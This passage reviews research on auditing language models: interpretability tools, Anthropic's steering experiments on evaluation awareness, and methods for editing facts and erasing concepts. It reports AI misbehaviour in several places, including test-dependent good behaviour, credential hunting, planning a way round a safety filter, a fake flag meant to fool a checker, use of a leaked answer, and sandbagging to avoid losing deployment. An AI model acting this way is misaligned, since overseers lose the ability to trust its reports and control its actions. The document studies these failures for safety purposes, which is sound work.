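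Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained good evidence, without involving the agent. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool, and it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on those. Even relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handled the test cases. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

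The gap partly reflects the agent's ability, and a more capable agent might do better with the same evidence. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the agent could give the best black-box tools a hint about what to look for, while the SAE and activation oracle tools always returned results from the same 50 generic prompts. AuditBench therefore provides good evidence that black-box tools currently work best, but weaker evidence about how much an expert could learn from a model's internals.

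### When the model can explain itself

Black-box methods have an obvious advantage when a model will reveal its flaw if asked in the right way. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small models, each with a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions. A model might be given ten pieces of information and use between one and four of them to decide whether to buy a car. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their rule correctly, a third to explain it confidently but falsely, and a third to give no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

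Let A be the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the ten decisions and the model's explanation, and let B be the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ B − A ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about a new decision, beyond what the decisions, the explanation and the new case already provide. A tool can produce a great deal of accurate information about a model and still leave I at zero, if none of it bears on the decision or if the model has already given it away.

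When the models' explanations were correct, prompting them to complete "yes, because" or "no, because" did at least as well as every white-box method. When the explanations were false or missing, the best white-box methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These were gradient methods, which estimate how much the answer depends on each piece of information. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which translates a middle-layer activation into the words it would predict) gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which piece of information the model was reading and its value, not whether the rule used it.

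### Planted flaws and natural ones

Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules are informative, because a method that struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. This is reasonable as long as planting a flaw doesn't make it harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found signs that it can. The training had damaged the 80 Pando models they examined. The models' chat quality was about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. When the researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but some of the logit lens's failure in the original test may have been a side effect of how the models were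 trained.

In another 163 models with planted medical biases, the direction of the effect varied. Among models that gave Asian patients low doses, those that retained more medical knowledge showed more signs of the bias in their activations. But signs of the bias were fewer in models that favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women if they had retained better chat quality. So no simple correction would turn a result on a damaged model into a result on a healthy one.

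The way a flaw is planted can affect how well white-box tools detect it, even when the behaviour looks the same from outside. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still did much better on some versions than on others. The differences mostly followed no consistent pattern, but a quirk was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed it into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. It was usually much harder still to detect when a clean model learned it by imitating a flawed model's replies.

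Some planted flaws are easy to find because they look out of place. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. An auditor can look at the activations where the model's reply begins and pick out any concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Natural flaws may leave no such trace. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. It usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1. The cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looked out of place.

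The researchers collected many such behaviours, mostly from real user conversations, and edited the prompts to establish what caused them. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs than from reading the conversation alone. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt responsible, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers, several of whom had helped to develop NLAs or activation oracles, tried hard to find a benefit, and even had Claude Fable 5 optimise the tools' prompts and settings overnight.

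Defenders often say that NLAs are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which people can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this too, using four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for possible causes. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This suggests that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than coming up with them. But the test covers only behaviours that someone has already noticed, and an auditor may not know that anything is wrong.

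Their main experiment also has a limit that is hard to avoid. The researchers needed an answer key for natural behaviours, so they used causes they could confirm by editing a prompt, but anyone who can edit the prompt can find those causes without looking inside the model. Interpretability would be most valuable where no edit gives a clear answer, such as when a model may have behaved well because it silently suspected a test. The failure on easier cases is a bad sign for these harder ones, but the experiment didn't measure them directly.

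This makes it risky to use a success rate from planted flaws in a real release decision. AuditBench's best tool has a success rate of 58%, just above the 57% of flawed models that the cautious developer needs an audit to exceed. But that rate comes from 14 behaviours that researchers picked, and AuditBench has no unflawed models from which to estimate false alarms. The rate also depends heavily on the type of target. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points on the models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which type of target most resembles a model with a natural flaw.

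## Cases where looking inside affected a decision about a real model

When a company audits a model that it plans to release, usually nobody can score a finding about its internals the way researchers score a guess about a planted flaw. Outsiders can at least ask what happened because of the finding. In rough order of consequence, it might have changed:

1. what the developer believes about the model
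2. how much confidence the developer states in a published report
3. the training data or training procedure
4. a safeguard
5. the release itself, which the developer might delay, restrict or cancel

A change further down the list isn't necessarily better, since a company could cancel a release over a mislabelled feature. Even a correct finding adds little if reading the model's replies would have led to the same change.

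The main cases below all come from Anthropic, which trained the models, examined them, used other Claude models for much of the grading, and wrote the reports. Anthropic has published many unflattering findings about its own models, but outsiders can't rerun most of these experiments because they don't have access to the models' activations.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Safety testers often use honeypots, made-up scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting files that would incriminate it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, behaved very well in them, but it also kept pointing out that they looked like tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that it did so in about 13% of conversations with the company's automated auditor, an AI agent that invents scenarios and plays the other characters. The UK AI Security Institute,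 a government body, tested an early version and saw such remarks in 16.6% of its own scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, could not rule out that the model deceived less partly because it recognised the tests.

Training might therefore have produced the good results by making the model better behaved or by making it quicker to suspect a test. Anthropic's researchers tried to separate these two explanations by looking inside the model.

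They began by using an SAE to find which features had become more active between an early snapshot of the model and the final one. On the honeypot prompts, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased the most. This comparison used only the prompts, so the increase couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested. On a set of blackmail scenarios, the largest increases were in features for machine-generated text and for discussions of AI safety.

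This still didn't show that the features affected what the model did, so the researchers suppressed them. They collected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences between the activations on two opposite prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then pushed the activations away from a vector at every token and reran the tests. The results varied a lot between tests:

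| Test | Remarks about being tested | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions with a vector suppressed | Misaligned actions by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 8–9% figure is the highest rate for any vector. Most vectors produced misaligned actions on between 1% and 5% of the honeypots, or on none. Ten random SAE features, suppressed as strongly as the chosen ones, produced none. That matters because any strong intervention might impair a model enough that it does something harmful. The control is imperfect because the random features matched the strength of only the chosen SAE features, and the researchers set the strength of the four difference vectors separately.

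The evidence that suppression has some effect is fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even if the 100 honeypots were a random sample of such scenarios, 8 misaligned actions would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The researchers also tuned the strength of the push to get the largest visible effect while keeping the replies coherent, and the headline number comes from the most effective of 14 vectors. But a single vector probably doesn't remove all of the model's awareness, so the true effect could be larger.

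In one honeypot, the model worked for a company that had been sharing its proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan was coming up, and the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log entry. The ordinary model refused, without mentioning that it might be in a test. With one of the testing vectors suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the original refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without the written deliberation that usually comes before such an action, so suppressing the vector may also have damaged its reasoning.

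Alternatively, the vectors might mix evaluation awareness with something like ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would make any model behave worse, whether or not it was being tested. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts used to produce the difference vectors contain nothing about good or bad conduct, but it doesn't rule it out.

Suppression also increased misbehaviour in longer conversations with the automated auditor. In one, the model had to train a content filter and had access to real user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature for suspicious content suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Across the 50 scenarios, the extra misbehaviour was mostly going along with harmful instructions, and the model didn't start pursuing goals of its own.

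Anthropic found it reassuring that the steered model, with some of its awareness of being tested suppressed, still did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 did in an ordinary test. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody had suppressed that awareness in Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4 also behaved better when it suspected a test, its measured rate of 11% was too low as well.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It called for more realistic tests, recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release, and released the model. It based the model's release protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, on tests of dangerous capabilities rather than on these experiments. So the white-box work changed what Anthropic believed and how it qualified its public claims, but it didn't change the release.

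Looking inside Sonnet 4.5 may also have contributed to a later change in training. For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some parts of training that it suspected were making evaluation awareness worse, with partial success. But Sonnet 4.5 had been talking openly about being tested, so Anthropic would have had a reason to make this change without looking inside.

How much could Anthropic have learned from the outside? It used one method that needs only the scores that two models give each possible next token:

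amplified score = new score + α (new score − old score)

With α = 1, this exaggerates whatever distinguishes Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4. In one scenario, the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 wrote nothing about a test, but the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it into manipulating information. This gave evidence of unspoken awareness without using features or probes.

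Researchers can also run a black-box version of the suppression experiment on models whose written reasoning they can edit. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes removing the passages in which a model reasoned about being tested, which increased covert misbehaviour. Inserting such passages into reasoning that had lacked them reduced it. This supports the same conclusion without access to activations, and it is much easier to interpret because anyone can read what the researchers removed. But unlike suppressing vectors, editing the text can't reach awareness that the model never writes down, and the speaker suggests this as one reason the edits had only a partial effect.

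### Claude Opus 4.6 and its malformed training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with an NLA, which turns activations into text descriptions. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to explain the switch, because Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

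The same thing happened in four more conversations, which had ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions kept referring to that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language. The model seemed to keep treating the user as someone who really spoke that language. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

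Few interpretability findings are more practical than this one, because a developer can correct or delete bad training examples. It counts as a change to training if Anthropic then did so, and otherwise as a change of belief.

A black-box search would probably have found the same data. A short program that detects the language of each prompt and answer could list every mismatch in the training set. Someone would have to think of running it, but a model that answers English questions in Russian is a strong hint. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for other strange behaviours, a language model can often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may have saved the researchers some time, and its descriptions made one explanation much more convincing than the others.

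The NLA was more useful in another investigation of the same model. Anthropic's automated auditor had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to do a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

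This might have been deception, or the model might have relied on its own arithmetic. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. References to deception and to something being incorrect appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked part of this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

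The result was a useful change of belief, because the two explanations call for different responses. A model that plans to mislead its users is a much more serious problem than one that should learn to mention when a tool's answer differs from its own. Black-box tests could have provided some of the same evidence. If the model faithfully reported the tool's answers on sums too hard for it to do unaided, that would support the same explanation. Those tests would be less able to show when the model first detected the discrepancy.

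Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to measure unspoken evaluation awareness. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any of those tokens clearly referred to a test. On 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

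These percentages are hard to interpret because one description out of 50 is enough. If just one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the method would still flag about 5% of transcripts:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

The researchers checked 50 real coding sessions, and the method flagged 2, both conversations about designing tests. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model openly said it was being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged, because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage. The researchers recommend the measure only for comparing one test or version with another.

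The NLA seems able to help developers choose between drafts of a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on every one, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise. A simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether it thinks the conversation was a test. The researchers object that the question might make the model notice things it had missed earlier, and that a deceptive model could lie. Both objections are reasonable, but only a direct comparison of the two methods would show how much the NLA adds.

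### Claude Mythos Preview and a decision made in 24 hours

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available, giving access only to a small group of partners for work on cyber-defence. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The model had shown this ability openly in capability tests.

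White-box evidence did play a part in an earlier decision. Anthropic had previously let its staff use new models as soon as routine tests during training looked good. This time it kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. In one check, the team suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and tested its behaviour. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and research leaders then lifted the block.

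White-box evidence contributed to a real go/no-go decision, which is rare. Its influence is hard to judge because the checks all agreed on the main question, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what would have happened if only the suppression test had gone badly.

The 24-hour review also missed the model's worst behaviour. Anthropic found it by monitoring later internal use, where early versions occasionally did reckless things to finish a task, such as searching a computer's memory for passwords and access keys they hadn't been given. Anthropic says the review missed this because it included too few long sessions, where such behaviour tended to appear. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't help if the test leaves out the situations where the bad behaviour occurs.

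#### How often the model suspected a test

Anthropic also measured unspoken awareness of a possible test throughout its automated audits, by generating descriptions of the activations at the start of each of the model's turns. It highlights that about 29% of transcripts contained at least one turn with such awareness, but the rate depends heavily on the unit counted. Each transcript is a single conversation, and an investigation can split into several. More than half of the complete investigations contained at least one such turn, though some of them ended with a debriefing that discussed the test openly. Only 7.6% of individual turns showed awareness, spoken or unspoken.

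How far to trust the audits depends partly on whether the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in behaviour between the kinds of scenario that raised the most suspicion and the others. In real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed signs of awareness, which suggests that the model rarely mistakes routine work for a test. This is weaker evidence about the tense situations that many of the audits simulate, where a model might wrongly suspect a test even in real use.

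Some of the suspicion arose in fairly ordinary conversations. In one, the model played an assistant at a credit union. A customer asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts, then made a few remarks that hinted at suicide. The model gently offered crisis resources, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person throughout, but the descriptions of its activations referred to an AI safety test. A separate probe for evaluation awareness gave the same result in this example, but overall the probe was noisy and matched the descriptions only weakly.

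The researchers then suppressed three vectors, one each for awareness of tests, sensitivity to being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. The model behaved moderately worse, mainly by helping with harmful requests more often. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Control vectors, built from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it, although this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.

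#### What turned up in the training transcripts

Anthropic also searched the model's training transcripts using SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It flagged transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active (roughly the top 1%). Claude then sorted these into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, such as stories about a deceptive character. People read the most worrying groups.

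One flagged transcript came from a task that required the model to delete some files. Because of a bug, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying them. The solution worked, so training would have rewarded it. Anthropic was concerned that this reward could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding.

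Anthropic says it sometimes acted on problems found through white-box work, which makes this the clearest case of such work changing how the company trained a model. Anthropic gives few details about which problems it acted on or how much difference the changes made.

A monitor that only reads transcripts could have caught many of them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger from misaligned behaviour by the same model, describes a test of such a monitor. The test used realistic examples of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. The monitor reliably flagged about 90% of the examples, but it often missed hacks in which the model did only the part of the task that would be graded. A useful next step would be to run both monitors on the same transcripts and count the genuine problems that only the white-box one finds.

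Black-box methods also did better when Anthropic tried to explain the reckless actions. The researchers struggled to trace changes in behaviour during training to specific internal representations, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different stages. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data explained the behaviour by turning up examples that had rewarded something very similar.

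Looking at a model's internals seems most useful when its written output leaves its intentions unclear. Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model then wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked number and chose a margin of error that would look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model's written reasoning showed this without any need for interpretability. Its intent in writing the broad search was less clear, but no worrying features were active at the time, which suggests that the leak was an accident.

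White-box methods can also give conflicting evidence about a model's intentions. When a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a program, the model planned a way round it. SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the text descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic's explanation is that the features tracked the model getting round a check, but not whether it thought this was wrong. That is plausible, but the conclusion then depends heavily on how someone interprets a label, and an auditor with only the SAE would probably have written a more alarming report.

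In the most unsettling training example, the model was supposed to complete a task without macros. It used macros anyway and added a variable that did nothing, called No_macro_used and set to True. The descriptions referred to tricking an automated checker, though the model had written nothing about being graded. Anthropic didn't test whether these hidden thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

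Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test this in a much simpler setting, with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number but hinted in the instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's description to refer to a penalty for even numbers, turned the difference between the two descriptions into a vector and added it at a single token. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. This intervention showed that unspoken information about rewards can change a model's answer, at least in a toy example.

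#### The weight of white-box evidence in the risk assessment

Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview concluded that the danger was very low, but higher than for earlier models. The main reason Anthropic gives for not worrying too much about evaluation awareness is that it monitors real internal use, where there is no test for the model to play to. But everyday work contains few extreme situations, so for those the company relies on its audits, and on the suppression experiments to check that evaluation awareness hasn't distorted the audit results.

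It calls those experiments "some evidence". It has no direct proof that suppression would reliably expose a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test, and it didn't use suppression in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers. "Some evidence" seems about right, though it doesn't specify how strong the evidence is.

A clean result is strong evidence that a problem is absent only if the method would usually have caught it. Anthropic could estimate how often suppression catches such problems by training models to misbehave only when they believe they are unobserved, then counting how many of them suppression exposes. The accuracy of this estimate would depend on how closely those models resembled ones that developed the problem naturally.

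### Later models and an adverse result

In an experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing the model's evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than it had in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model anyway. That may have been sensible, since the company had other evidence about how the model behaved. Still, no finding from inside a model blocked its release in any of the cases described here.

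*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic kept its overall verdict of very low risk for Opus 4.8, the next model in the series. Another commentary, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's evaluation awareness and stated some conclusions with more confidence than its methods justified. One reason is that many of the evaluating models belong to the same family as the model they evaluate, so they might agree because they share blind spots. This also applies to white-box work when a Claude model grades descriptions of another Claude model's activations. The commentary adds that none of this shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

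Even a high rate of evaluation awareness is little help in judging how far to trust an audit, unless someone also estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 29% for Mythos Preview, for instance, is the share of conversations in which the model seemed to consider that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected any choice.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 40% of its audit transcripts. If it misbehaved in 1% of those transcripts but would have misbehaved in 5% of them without that suspicion, the audit would have understated its overall rate of misbehaviour by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points. If the suspicion had only made the model's refusals more elaborate, the audit would have been accurate.

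A model that recognizes it is being tested doesn't always behave well. When Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, Apollo saw the highest rate of spoken evaluation awareness it had recorded, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. In its written reasoning, the model named Apollo and described scenarios as classic honeypots. It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its deployment. Apollo could see the awareness in the model's reasoning without looking at its activations.

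## Editing and steering a model at the place where a behaviour is found

When auditors find a problem in a model, engineers have to fix it. The obvious plan is to find where the model stores a fact or produces a behaviour and change it there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises a survey of more than 200 papers around this plan, with locating as the diagnosis and steering as the intervention.

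The usual alternative to a targeted edit is fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can change weights all over the model, including many unrelated to the problem, so a small edit in the right place should do less damage. For this to work, researchers have to find where the behaviour comes from, and that place also has to be a good one to edit, which it often isn't.

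### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They located the fact with causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
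2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the encoding of "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a saved activation at one token and one layer (or at a few neighbouring layers).

The tracing effect of that activation is

probability of "Seattle" in the restored run − probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run

Over 1,000 facts, the effects were largest in the last layers at the end of the sentence and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. The effect in the last layers is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. The effect in the middle layers was a new finding, and most of it came from the MLPs, which raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

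The researchers guessed that these MLPs work like a lookup table. In each one, a matrix W turns a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value, which holds what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed k by averaging the model's activations over short texts ending in "Space Needle". They then searched for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris" while changing its general idea of what the Space Needle is as little as possible. Finally, they changed the matrix:

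new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ ÷ (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it limits how much the edit disturbs other facts. Multiplying the edited matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v. The added matrix is one column of numbers times one row, which makes it "rank-one" and gives the method its name, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. It made the false answer more likely than the true one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time when they reworded the sentence. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning a single layer inserted the false facts just as reliably, but the true answer was then more likely for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

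### Why a correct location may not help

ROME's success seemed to confirm the plan, since the researchers had traced facts to the middle layers and could rewrite them there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already reproduced correctly. They then used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers.

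They measured an edit's success by how far it moved the probability of the new answer towards 1. For tracing, they measured what share of the probability lost to noise came back when they restored the activations. In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it, so if restoring the activations raised it to 0.4, the share recovered would be 0.399 ÷ 0.922, or about 43%.

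The size of a layer's tracing effect barely predicted edit success. If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

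Edits at layer 6 were about 99% successful on average, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got much the same result with other editing methods, other measures of success, a second model and a second dataset. They also tried tasks where the location should matter more, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. That was on a task with little practical use, in which they gave the model the same noisy subject that tracing uses and edited the model to answer correctly anyway.

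Tracing shows where information about the answer travels when the model runs normally. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that an edit could also change the answer at many other places. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers, so a strong enough addition at layer 6 might outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute. This would explain how tracing can find the correct location without helping to choose where to edit.

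Tracing did help researchers choose which token to edit, and averages over many facts pointed to a good default layer, but tracing didn't help them choose a better layer for each fact. Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best editing layer, regardless of subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in blanks. Three methods of locating facts agreed closely with one another, but in a model called Dream, the correlation between their results and the best layers to edit was only 0.33.

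*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results for tracing. In a version of Google's Gemma 3, edits at layers chosen by tracing scored 95.2 for reliability, against 94.8 for always editing the last three layers. On a fine-grained test of generalisation, the scores were 75.0 and 70.9. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the scores to 96.0 for reliability and 76.3 for generalisation. Tracing can therefore improve on a poor default, but knowing where a fact is located brought only a modest gain.

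### Erasing a concept

Removing dangerous knowledge or private data from a model takes more than changing its answers, because a little retraining can bring back what an edit only suppressed. Hase and colleagues counted an erasure as successful if the answer became less likely, which suppression alone can achieve. Where the edit is made could matter more for actually removing the information, which researchers call unlearning.

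Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced PISCES, a method for removing a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or guns, from a model's weights. It uses the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The numbers a depend on the input, but the vectors v are part of the model's weights. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can therefore split the vectors into features too.

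The researchers look for features related to the concept by checking which words each feature makes more or less likely. A program proposes candidates and a person filters them. For each remaining feature, the researchers measure how strongly every vector contains it and select those that reach at least a fraction τ of the highest value. They set the feature to −μ times the highest value in those vectors, then rebuild the vectors and write them back into the model. Raising μ makes the edit stronger. Lowering τ extends it to more vectors, which is more thorough, but every rebuilt vector contains a small error, and the errors add up.

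The PISCES evaluation covered 11 concepts, with 50 open-ended questions about each. To measure collateral damage, it also included questions about similar topics (*The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter, for example), a general-knowledge exam, and a check that the model could still follow instructions. In the last test, the edited model was retrained on text about the concept, excluding passages that answered the test questions, and then asked the questions again. Any answers it recovered had probably remained in the weights after the edit.

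The table gives scores as percentages of the unedited model's score. RMU is a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the concept, and ELM trains a small add-on to change what the model writes about it.

| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
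| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform about equally well until the retraining, which restores nearly everything that RMU had removed. PISCES does clearly better on this test, but about two thirds of the original performance still returns. A company that used PISCES to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with public weights would probably only slow down anyone willing to retrain the model.

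PISCES also depends on the SAE having clear features for the concept. It worked best for concepts such as baseball and golf and less well for uranium, which is closer to what a safety team would want to erase.

Some of the knowledge that survives seems to lie outside the MLPs. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) also edits the token embeddings, the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent each token. The method splits the embeddings into directions that related tokens share and subtracts those linked to the concept. On Llama, the full method reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept from 84% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After retraining, accuracy rose to only 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for two earlier methods.

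These figures aren't comparable with those for PISCES, because the questions were different. The original PISCES tests used only open-ended questions about the erased concepts. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it mainly stops a model from producing answers in its own words, and it did badly when the model only had to recognise the right answer. Two of the three researchers had worked on PISCES.

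The new method has side effects too. Accuracy on similar topics fell from 92% to 76%. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Gemma could still discuss Prince Harry after Harry Potter was erased. The edits apply to English tokens, so a model might keep an erased concept in other languages.

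Researchers normally can't check whether unlearning would work better if it changed exactly the right weights, because they don't know which weights those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by planting information in weights they had chosen. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. Each group of profiles could change only its own 5% of weights, picked at random from most of the model's weights. They then scored how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the weights where the information was planted, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

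In the smaller model's test on email addresses, the best existing method suppressed the information well but scored 0.515. The researchers specified where a much simpler method should look, and it scored 0.915. The simpler method also leaked the fewest email addresses after retraining, but the best existing method did equally well on numerical details such as phone numbers.

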